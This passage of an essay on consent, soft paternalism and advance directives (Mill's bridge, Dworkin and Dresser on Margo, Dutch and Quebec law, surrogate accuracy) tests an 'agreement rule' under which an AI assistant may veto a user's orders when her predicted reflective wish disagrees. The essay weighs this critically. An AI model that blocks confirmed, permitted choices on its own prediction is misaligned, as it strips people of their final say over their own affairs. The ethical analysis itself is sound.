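The other objection is that hypothetical consent does not help explain why an act is permissible. Suppose the transfusion is permissible because the woman would consent, and she would consent because she wants to live and cares about her family. If "because" is transitive, the transfusion is permissible because she wants to live and cares about her family, and the explanation does not need her hypothetical consent. By the same argument, if a better-informed Alice would see a dietitian because her test results are alarming, the test results are the reason for going, and the prediction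 that she would go is not a further reason. Enoch notes that the prediction could still be useful as evidence, even if the argument succeeds.

Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can sometimes do more than this, because autonomy involves two concerns. Sovereignty is having the final say over one's own affairs, and only actual consent can secure it. Nonalienation is, roughly, living by one's own deep commitments, and what a person would have agreed to can matter for that. The unconscious woman can't exercise her sovereignty tonight, but her doctors can still avoid treating her in a way that conflicts with her deep commitments, so it would matter if they learned that she was a Jehovah's Witness.

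The objection about unused powers barely weakens the agreement rule, because the rule never lets the AI act on a predicted "yes" when Alice has refused to consent. The distinction between sovereignty and nonalienation poses a harder problem for the rule. An order that Alice would deeply regret might alienate her from her own values, which is a reason to warn her. But if she hears the warning and repeats the order, blocking it protects her from alienation by taking away her final say.

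The rule also needs a way to handle people who have no present wish. If an AI treats the unconscious woman as indifferent, the rule permits the transfusion, because indifference doesn't block an action. But the same reading would let Alice's assistant open a new savings account for her while she is asleep and has no opinion about it. The emergency exception avoids this by requiring both that the matter is urgent and that nobody can get an answer in time. It doesn't cover the savings account, which can wait until Alice wakes up.

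### The man on the bridge

A person's present wish sometimes rests on a mistake that nobody has time to correct. In a passage that Ben-Moshe quotes, John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Mill allows a bystander to seize him without any real loss of liberty, since liberty is doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge is merely risky, the bystander may only warn the man, because only the man himself can judge whether crossing is worth the danger. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people too delirious, excited or absorbed to think properly.

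What the agreement rule requires depends on which of the man's present wishes counts. If it is his wish to keep walking, his struggles are a veto, and an AI guarding the bridge must let him fall. If it is his wish to reach the other side alive, both his present and idealized wishes favour stopping him. Mill counts the wish to cross alive, which is reasonable here because the man doesn't know the bridge is unsafe and would almost certainly thank whoever stopped him. Alice's general wish to be healthy would be a poor reason to cancel her burger, since she already knows how burgers affect her health.

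Philosophers call Mill's position soft paternalism. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a version in which the state may prevent people from harming themselves when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary. He counted conduct as less than fully voluntary if it came from compulsion, misinformation, excitement, clouded judgment, or immature or defective reasoning. Once the man knows about the bridge and is thinking clearly, a soft paternalist must let him cross.

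Soft paternalism seems to conflict with medical practice over the patient who misunderstands the urgent operation. His refusal is misinformed, so a soft paternalist could argue for treating him by force, and some philosophers have defended forced care in similar cases. But there are two good reasons to treat him differently from the man on the bridge. Holding someone's arm for a minute is a much smaller intrusion than cutting him open. And doctors who could override any misinformed refusal would be tempted to find misinformation in every refusal they disliked, which is the habit White describes.

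A short pause is an assistant's equivalent of holding the man's arm. If Alice tries to send $4,000 to an account that her bank has just linked to fraud, the assistant can hold the payment until she has read the warning. If she then confirms that the account belongs to her brother, the assistant should send the money.

Ben-Moshe would extend soft paternalism to people like Mr. R., the paralysed rider who asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. He argues that a choice isn't fully someone's own if it falls short of what their true or ideal self would choose. He gives the example of a Jehovah's Witness who says that he most values obeying God, even if he dies for it, and also that he most values seeing his daughter graduate next spring. The contradiction is a reason to doubt that his refusal of blood is fully autonomous. Ben-Moshe raises a similar doubt about a Witness who suddenly agrees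 to a transfusion, so the test can cast doubt on consent as well as refusal.

This is the closest soft paternalism comes to supporting the agreement rule's second veto, but it stretches the idea a long way. Feinberg's conditions pick out specific defects, such as a false belief or a fever, that other people can look for. But nearly everyone has inconsistent values, so a doctor or an AI could use Ben-Moshe's test to question almost any choice. The contradiction is a good reason to ask the Witness about his daughter, but if he has thought about her and still refuses, the case for overriding him is weak.

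### How much people understand

How well a system that relies on people's actual answers works depends on how well those people understand what they are being asked. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies that tested what participants, or the parents and guardians who decided for them, had understood.

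| What people understood or could do | Share |
|---|---|
| They were free to withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| The potential risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Name at least one risk | 54.9% |
| What a placebo is for | 53.3% |
| That chance decided who got which treatment | 52.1% |

These shares had not risen over 30 years. If they all applied to a single group of people, at most 52% would understand all three of the freedom to withdraw, the risks and the role of chance. If understanding one were independent of understanding the others, about 26% would.

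Some of these people may have understood when they agreed and forgotten later, because researchers tested certain groups months or years afterward. Results also vary widely from place to place. *The reality of informed consent*, another review, reports that 96% of participants in one study knew that taking part was voluntary, compared with 53.6% in another. In a third study, the figure was 85% among urban participants and 21% among rural ones.

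People are also poor judges of how well they have understood. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) asked 334 American adults to imagine joining a study of a drug to prevent strokes. Each read one of three consent forms and then answered 14 questions without looking back. Those who read the original 21-page form averaged 65.7%, yet 93.2% of them felt well or very well informed. A plainer 14-page version raised the average score to 79.3%. A three-page version averaged 69.3%, not significantly better than the original. The participants weren't real patients and had nobody to ask, so people in an actual trial might do better.

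Philosophers disagree about whether poor understanding makes consent invalid. The standard view, as Millum and Bromwich call it in *Informed Consent*, is that it does, which would mean that many participants in these studies never validly agreed. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person hasn't understood everything the researcher had to disclose. Others think people only need a fair chance to understand. Even so, a doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should at least try to explain it again. An assistant that talks to Alice all day will discover her misunderstandings more often than a doctor with a form would, so it will have to repeat explanations more often.

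An AI shouldn't treat a quick "yes" as proof that someone understands, and asking "Do you understand?" adds little. Before a serious decision, the AI could ask Alice to say in her own words what will happen to her money if the investment fails. If she gets it wrong, the AI can explain again in plainer language and ask once more whether she wants to go ahead.

Better explanations also reduce the benefit of a second check. In the earlier invented example, following present wishes alone allowed 63 good actions and 6 bad ones. Suppose half of those bad actions come from misunderstandings, and careful explanation prevents two-thirds of these without putting Alice off any good actions. That leaves 4 bad actions. Also requiring an independent prediction of her idealized wish would still block 6.3 good actions but prevent only 3.2 bad ones. The second check would then be worthwhile only if a typical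 bad action did at least about twice as much harm as a typical good action does good, up from 1.3 times as much without the better explanations.

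## When an advance directive and a present wish conflict

A doctor can explain a choice again to a patient who has misunderstood it, but only while the patient can follow the explanation. People write advance directives for the time when they no longer can follow one. A directive raises few problems if its author is permanently unconscious, because she has no present wish to conflict with it. Dementia is harder, because people can still enjoy everyday life for years after they lose the ability to weigh a medical decision.

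Philosophers usually discuss this conflict through the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, recounts that Margo painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in seemingly random order, and didn't appear to remember people's names. Firlik described her as "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known.

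The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later asked readers to imagine that Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. If she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure, her doctors have to decide whether to let her die.

### Dworkin's case for the directive

Dworkin argues for following the patient's directive, on the grounds of both her autonomy and her own good. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin 1986) first made the argument from autonomy. It asks why we should ever respect decisions that seem bad for the people who make them. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. That answer would give directives little support, because people are poor judges of what would be good for them in circumstances they have never experienced.

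Dworkin rejects the view that we should respect people's choices because they know best what is good for them. He points out that we let people smoke even when they themselves think they would be better off stopping, and we let patients refuse treatment so that someone else can have it. On his "integrity view", autonomy protects people's general ability to shape a life around their own character and convictions. On this view, someone with serious dementia has lost that ability, so her present choices lack the authority of her directive, which she wrote while she could still judge what kind of life she wanted to have led. Dworkin calls the right to make such decisions in advance precedent autonomy.

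Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood even if he later begs for it. Suppose the man loses his nerve and pleads for a transfusion while he is still competent. Dworkin would give it to him, even if the man were sure to regret it the next day. Now suppose instead that an accident has deranged the man, and he demands blood but will be appalled when he recovers. Dworkin thinks a transfusion would then violate his autonomy. The man wants the blood in both cases and will regret it in both, so Dworkin concludes that the difference is his competence, and that a past decision stands until the person who made it changes it while competent.

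The comparison is persuasive about the Witness but may not extend to Margo. He will recover and have to live with what his doctors did, whereas she will never recover. Perhaps a past decision binds only when the person who made it has lost competence but will later regain it and object.

Dworkin accepts that his view has "austere consequences". If a patient with dementia pleads for treatment that she once refused, he holds that her autonomy requires doctors to deny it. They may be unable to bring themselves to refuse, or may have good reasons other than autonomy to treat her, but treating her would still violate her autonomy. Like Berlin's doctor who restrains a delirious patient, they would have to admit that they were overriding someone.

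The argument from Margo's own good relies on the distinction between experiential and critical interests, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. Experiential interests are interests in how life feels, such as Margo's pleasure in painting. Critical interests are interests in the success of what one cares about, and they can outlast any awareness of them. For example, if a sailor loved a wooden boat, we can preserve it for his sake after he dies. Dworkin holds that critical interests matter more, and that Margo still has an interest in avoiding a final stage of life that she considered degrading, even though she no longer thinks about it.

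This is surprising because Dworkin also holds that nothing improves a person's life unless that person endorses it. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, explains how the two views fit together. Dworkin goes by a person's current convictions about her life as a whole or, if she no longer has any, by the ones she used to hold.

### Dresser's case for the present patient

In *Dworkin on Dementia*, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser (1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. A treatment decision can affect only Margo's present and future, and hastening her death would take away a life she now likes.

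Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, cites evidence that healthy people often overestimate how unhappy illness or injury would make them, and that many who become disabled adjust better than they expected. Patients with dementia often adapt too. By the time a directive applies, the patient may have forgotten the values behind it and have new concerns, which show in what she says and does. Dresser argues that doctors and families should examine how each option would affect the patient and reject those that would be painful or distressing.

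*Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* replies that people make decisions all the time without knowing how things will turn out, so Margo's ignorance is no reason to disregard her decision. But most of these people can change course once they know more. Someone who hates a new job can resign, while Margo, on Dworkin's account, has lost the power to revoke her directive.

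How much her ignorance matters depends on why she signed the directive. If she refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, she was mistaken, and following the directive would let her die because of that mistake. If she thought, "I don't want to end that way, however happy I am", Firlik's description of her wouldn't have changed her mind. A directive is therefore much more useful when it includes its author's reasons.

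Another objection to Dresser's view is that it ignores most of Margo's life. The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* cites the legal scholar Nancy Rhoden's complaint that attending only to the present patient treats her as though she had never been competent. Franklin-Hall's example of Mr. Amato shows the same problem in a case where nobody's life is at stake. He once considered privacy essential to living with dignity, but now wanders half-dressed around his care home and doesn't seem to mind. If only his present concerns count, the staff don't harm him by allowing this, a conclusion his children find hard to accept.

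Dresser has also argued that severe dementia may leave so little memory and personality that the patient is a different person from the one who signed the directive. Margo's directive would then be someone else's. Dworkin believes that identity survives even the worst dementia, but concedes that if it doesn't, he would have to abandon many of his conclusions. The bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock suggest that the earlier person might keep something like a property right over a successor who is no longer a person, as people do over their own corpses. That comparison fits Margo poorly, because she still enjoys her novel.

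### What a patient may still value

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) accepts much of Dworkin's theory but denies that dementia ends critical interests. Dworkin thinks a person needs a view of her life as a whole to have an opinion about her critical interests, while Jaworska requires only that the person can still value things. According to Carter, valuing differs from merely wanting because people think their values are correct, tie them to their sense of self-worth, and consider them important apart from any experience they bring.

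The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who prized her independence and didn't want doctors to prolong her life if she developed Alzheimer's. She is now in the middle stages of the disease and cares about her family but no longer about her independence. She is too confused to act on her current values by herself, so Dworkin would follow her earlier ones. Jaworska would have someone help her act on her current values, which give her a strong reason to go on living.

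It isn't clear whether Margo still values anything. If she would be ashamed to paint badly, she values painting. But if she just likes the feel of the brush, she may have only experiential interests, and this argument wouldn't protect her. In her encyclopedia entry, Jaworska also argues that a patient who no longer values anything can have an interest in surviving that outweighs an earlier wish for a dignified ending, because a few years of dementia can do only so much damage to the story of an otherwise successful life.

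Franklin-Hall thinks a person's earlier and present values can both matter. In his example, Ms. Bell used to care about keeping heirlooms in the family, but now happily gives them to neighbours. If she can still understand why they mattered to her and has changed her mind, her new view counts. If she can no longer think about the question, her old value remains her last real judgment on it, although she also has present concerns, such as making people happy. This seems more plausible than discarding either set of values, but Franklin-Hall deliberately avoids life-and-death cases, where compromise may be impossible. Margo's doctor, for example, has to either give her antibiotics or withhold them.

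Carter would overrule the directive when a painless treatment would save Margo's life. Defenders of Dworkin can compare her present values to the values someone has while on a hallucinogenic drug, which we wouldn't consider that person's own. Carter replies that people's values often change for ordinary reasons, and recalls being certain at eighteen that life would be incomplete without a chance at a career in music. A preference can be authentic without fitting a lifelong plan, so Margo's settled contentment can be evidence of an authentic preference.

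### What the agreement rule does with Margo

Under the agreement rule, Margo's directive counts as evidence of what she would want on reflection, not as her present wish or her idealized one. The same is true of Alice's earlier request to her assistant. The directive is better evidence if Margo had nursed a parent through dementia before she signed it.

Dworkin would say that treating the directive as evidence misses its point. Precedent autonomy requires that the patient actually made a decision about the circumstances she is now in. He won't accept a guess based on her habits and character, because autonomy lets people make their own lives and doesn't allow others to make "a life they think most consistent" for them. Under the agreement rule, however, a sufficiently confident guess could outweigh the directive she signed.

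Someone also has to decide which Margo to idealize. *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients* (Dresser, 2004) describes the legal standard of substituted judgment, which asks what the patient would choose if she were "miraculously lucid for an interval" and knew she would soon return to her condition. A lucid Margo might well stand by her directive. If we instead kept her present concerns and added only information and clear reasoning, she would probably choose the antibiotics.

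Suppose we use the lucid Margo's preferences as the idealized ones and conclude that she would refuse treatment, while present Margo wants to live. The result then depends on how the hospital has set up its orders.

| What happens if the AI does nothing | Action it considers | Present wish | Idealized wish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margo gets no antibiotics | Order them | Yes | No | She goes untreated and probably dies |
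| The hospital's protocol starts them automatically | Cancel them | No | Yes | She gets them and probably lives |

As with Alice's subscription, the outcome depends on the default, so the designer who chooses the default settles the dispute before consulting anyone's wishes. If keeping patients alive is always the default, no directive like Margo's can take effect while its author enjoys life, which is close to Dresser's view. Making non-treatment the default gives Dworkin's answer.

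The table also assumes that Margo has a present wish about antibiotics, though she may not know what they are. An AI that treated her as indifferent would follow only her idealized wish and leave her untreated in both hospitals. Her delight in painting is surely some sign that she wants to live, much as Mill took the man on the bridge to want to reach the other side. Inferring this wish requires interpretation, as does treating her as indifferent.

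### Dutch and Quebec law

Dutch law lets a doctor act on a written request for euthanasia after the patient has lost the capacity to decide. In April 2016, a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease in a nursing home. She had written that she wanted euthanasia rather than life in a home for people with dementia, but a later version of her directive said she wanted it when she herself thought the time was right. In the home, she often said she wanted to die, but at other times she said it wasn't time yet. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. She still tried to get up during the procedure, and her relatives held her while the doctor finished.

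Prosecutors charged the doctor with murder. The trial court acquitted her in 2019, finding that the doctor hadn't needed to ask the woman to confirm a wish she could no longer form. In April 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal. It ruled that doctors may follow a written request from a patient with advanced dementia if they meet the law's other requirements, including that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Doctors may interpret an unclear request using other evidence of what the patient meant. The patient's later words and behaviour still count, because they may show that the patient's condition isn't the one they had in mind when they wrote the request.

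Quebec gives a present refusal more power. Since October 30, 2024, people with a serious and incurable illness that will take away their capacity have been able to request an assisted death in advance, describing the symptoms that should lead to it. Before acting on the request, doctors must find that the patient has those symptoms and appears to be suffering unbearably. If the patient then refuses, the doctor must respect the refusal, whatever the request says.

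This is closer to the agreement rule, since a present "no" blocks the action. But a patient who expresses no view can still receive an assisted death, and her earlier request replaces any prediction of what she would want on reflection. Under the agreement rule, the Dutch doctor would have had to stop if "not yet" expressed the woman's present wish. Her movements during the procedure are harder to interpret, since she was sedated and may have been reacting to discomfort.

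Neither law would let a doctor end Margo's life, because she isn't suffering. Refusing antibiotics in advance is different, because patients can usually refuse treatment without having to show that they will suffer. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes a valid advance refusal binding unless the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. It is unclear whether happily painting the same picture every day would count as inconsistent.

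### Asking in advance to be overruled

Some people write directives because they expect to object later. In a severe episode of bipolar disorder, someone may refuse treatment they would want when well. A self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, instructs clinicians to treat them anyway. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the person signs it with a member of the treatment team and can't revoke it in the circumstances for which they wrote it. Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives.

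For *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues surveyed people through a British charity's mailing list. They asked whether it was a good idea to have one's advance care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 77% said definitely or probably yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no.

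The researchers then analysed 565 people's reasons. Of the 463 supporters in this group, 89% wrote that illness distorts their thinking. The 65 opponents more often raised practical problems, and 26 of them wrote that their thinking when unwell was valid. Supporters were also more likely to have experienced what they might be agreeing to, as 36% had been detained in hospital at least once, compared with 25% of opponents.

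Support may be lower among people with bipolar disorder in general. Only 5.6% of those on the mailing list completed the survey or its version for carers, and the question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. It also didn't mention detention or forced medication. Even so, hundreds of people with experience of the illness want others to follow their earlier wishes over their later ones. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, by contrast, has called for abolishing all involuntary treatment.

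A person may write an advance directive asking for treatment even if they later refuse it. The agreement rule would defeat the purpose of such a directive. Once the person refuses, their present wish is against treatment, so the rule would block the treatment even if they would want it on reflection.

Requiring agreement upholds an advance request not to act more reliably than a request to act. Suppose a man asks his assistant not to make large payments while he is manic, and then, during a manic episode, tells it to buy a $9,000 motorcycle. Not paying is the default, so the assistant's prediction that he would object on reflection is enough to stop the purchase. But if he had also asked it to call his clinic to get him treated, and he now tells it not to, the requirement forbids the call because he objects now.

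A designer could stop giving a person's present wishes a veto once the person loses the capacity to decide, as Dworkin's theory suggests. But people want self-binding directives partly so that clinicians can step in early, and the main worry Gergel and colleagues identify is how to be sure that capacity is already impaired by then. In the first days of mania, someone may still understand and weigh the facts. They are then like the competent Jehovah's Witness who pleads for a blood transfusion, whose plea Dworkin would honour.

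These directives are easier to defend than Margo's because people with bipolar disorder can say after they recover whether the clinicians were right to overrule them, and can rewrite the directive if they disagree. Gergel and colleagues cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients later considered their involuntary treatment justified.

### How stable treatment wishes are

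If wishes about treatment tend to last, a directive is better evidence of what someone would want now. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues reviewed studies that asked people about end-of-life care more than once in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014). In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences to forgo treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive it, which gives some support to refusals like Margo's.

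A newer and less reassuring review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), examined 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions.

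The reviews disagree partly because they count instability differently. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change, and used the highest figure when a study reported several. If patients have a 10% chance of changing their answer each time researchers ask again, 10% will have changed it after one repeat and 47% will have changed it at least once after six, though their wishes are equally stable in both cases. But asking more often can reveal real changes that two widely spaced interviews would miss.

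Some of the changes look like reactions to passing moods or mistakes. Murali and colleagues found that changes were linked to hopelessness, recent hospital stays, and patients' misunderstanding of their prognosis. They recommend preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes, rather than relying on what patients wrote earlier.

The wish to live longer may be especially likely to change. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, which followed frail older people for 24 weeks, only 61% were consistent about whether extending life was important to them, compared with 86% for comfort. These studies followed people who could still answer questions, so they can't show how often someone like Margo would stand by her directive if she could understand it again.

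### How well relatives and AI systems predict them

Most people never write a directive, and many directives don't cover the decision that comes up, so doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates answered questions about hypothetical treatments. The surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them.

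A prediction of the patient's wishes is even less reliable if those wishes may have changed. Suppose a relative has a 68% chance of correctly naming which of two treatments the patient wanted last year, and there is an independent 30% chance that the patient would now choose the other. The relative's answer then matches the current wish in 0.68 × 0.7 + 0.32 × 0.3 ≈ 57% of cases, which is not much better than a coin toss.

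Relatives may also have interests of their own. Dresser reports that critics worry substituted judgment lets relatives present their own values as the patient's. She cites studies of nursing homes that allowed relatives to sign "advance directives" for residents who could no longer decide. She thinks a family shouldn't be able to refuse oral antibiotics for someone with mild dementia who still enjoys many activities and relationships.

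In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical alternative called the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences, then use the results to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. Such a model can be accurate even with little information about the individual patient. If 70% of people would refuse a certain treatment, a program that always predicted refusal would be right 70% of the time, slightly more often than the relatives in the review.

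More recent proposals would train a language model on the individual patient's emails, posts and other digital records. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if the records show what the patient wanted, people can read them directly and see the context, and that if they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer based at best on what similar people prefer.

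The dilemma is a little too simple, because the evidence may be a few remarks scattered through twenty years of messages, more than any family could read in a night. But software could find those remarks and show them to the family without imitating the patient. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends personalized prediction, arguing that relatives are often wrong and find these decisions very stressful. It adds that there is often no single best medical option, so the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks.

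There is still little evidence about whether AI or relatives better predict what a patient wants. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests that AI may prove more reliable, but acknowledges that research has yet to compare the two properly. It also claims that relatives do no better than chance, which is too harsh, since they do better than the 50% that random guesses on a yes-or-no question would achieve. The paper also raises a problem that better data may not solve. A model trained on Margo's old emails might predict what she used to think about dementia but not what she wants now that she has it. The paper therefore recommends using predictions as one consideration among several.

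Under the agreement rule, such a prediction could block treatment by itself. Suppose 100 contented patients with dementia need a simple lifesaving treatment and show every sign of wanting to live. The default is not to treat them. On reflection, 80 would want the treatment and 20 would refuse it. If predictions are 68% accurate for both groups, the rule blocks treatment for about 14 of the 20, but also for about 26 of the 80. Raising the accuracy to 90% would reduce the 26 to 8. These patients can't challenge the prediction, and if it wrongly blocks treatment, they die before anyone finds out.
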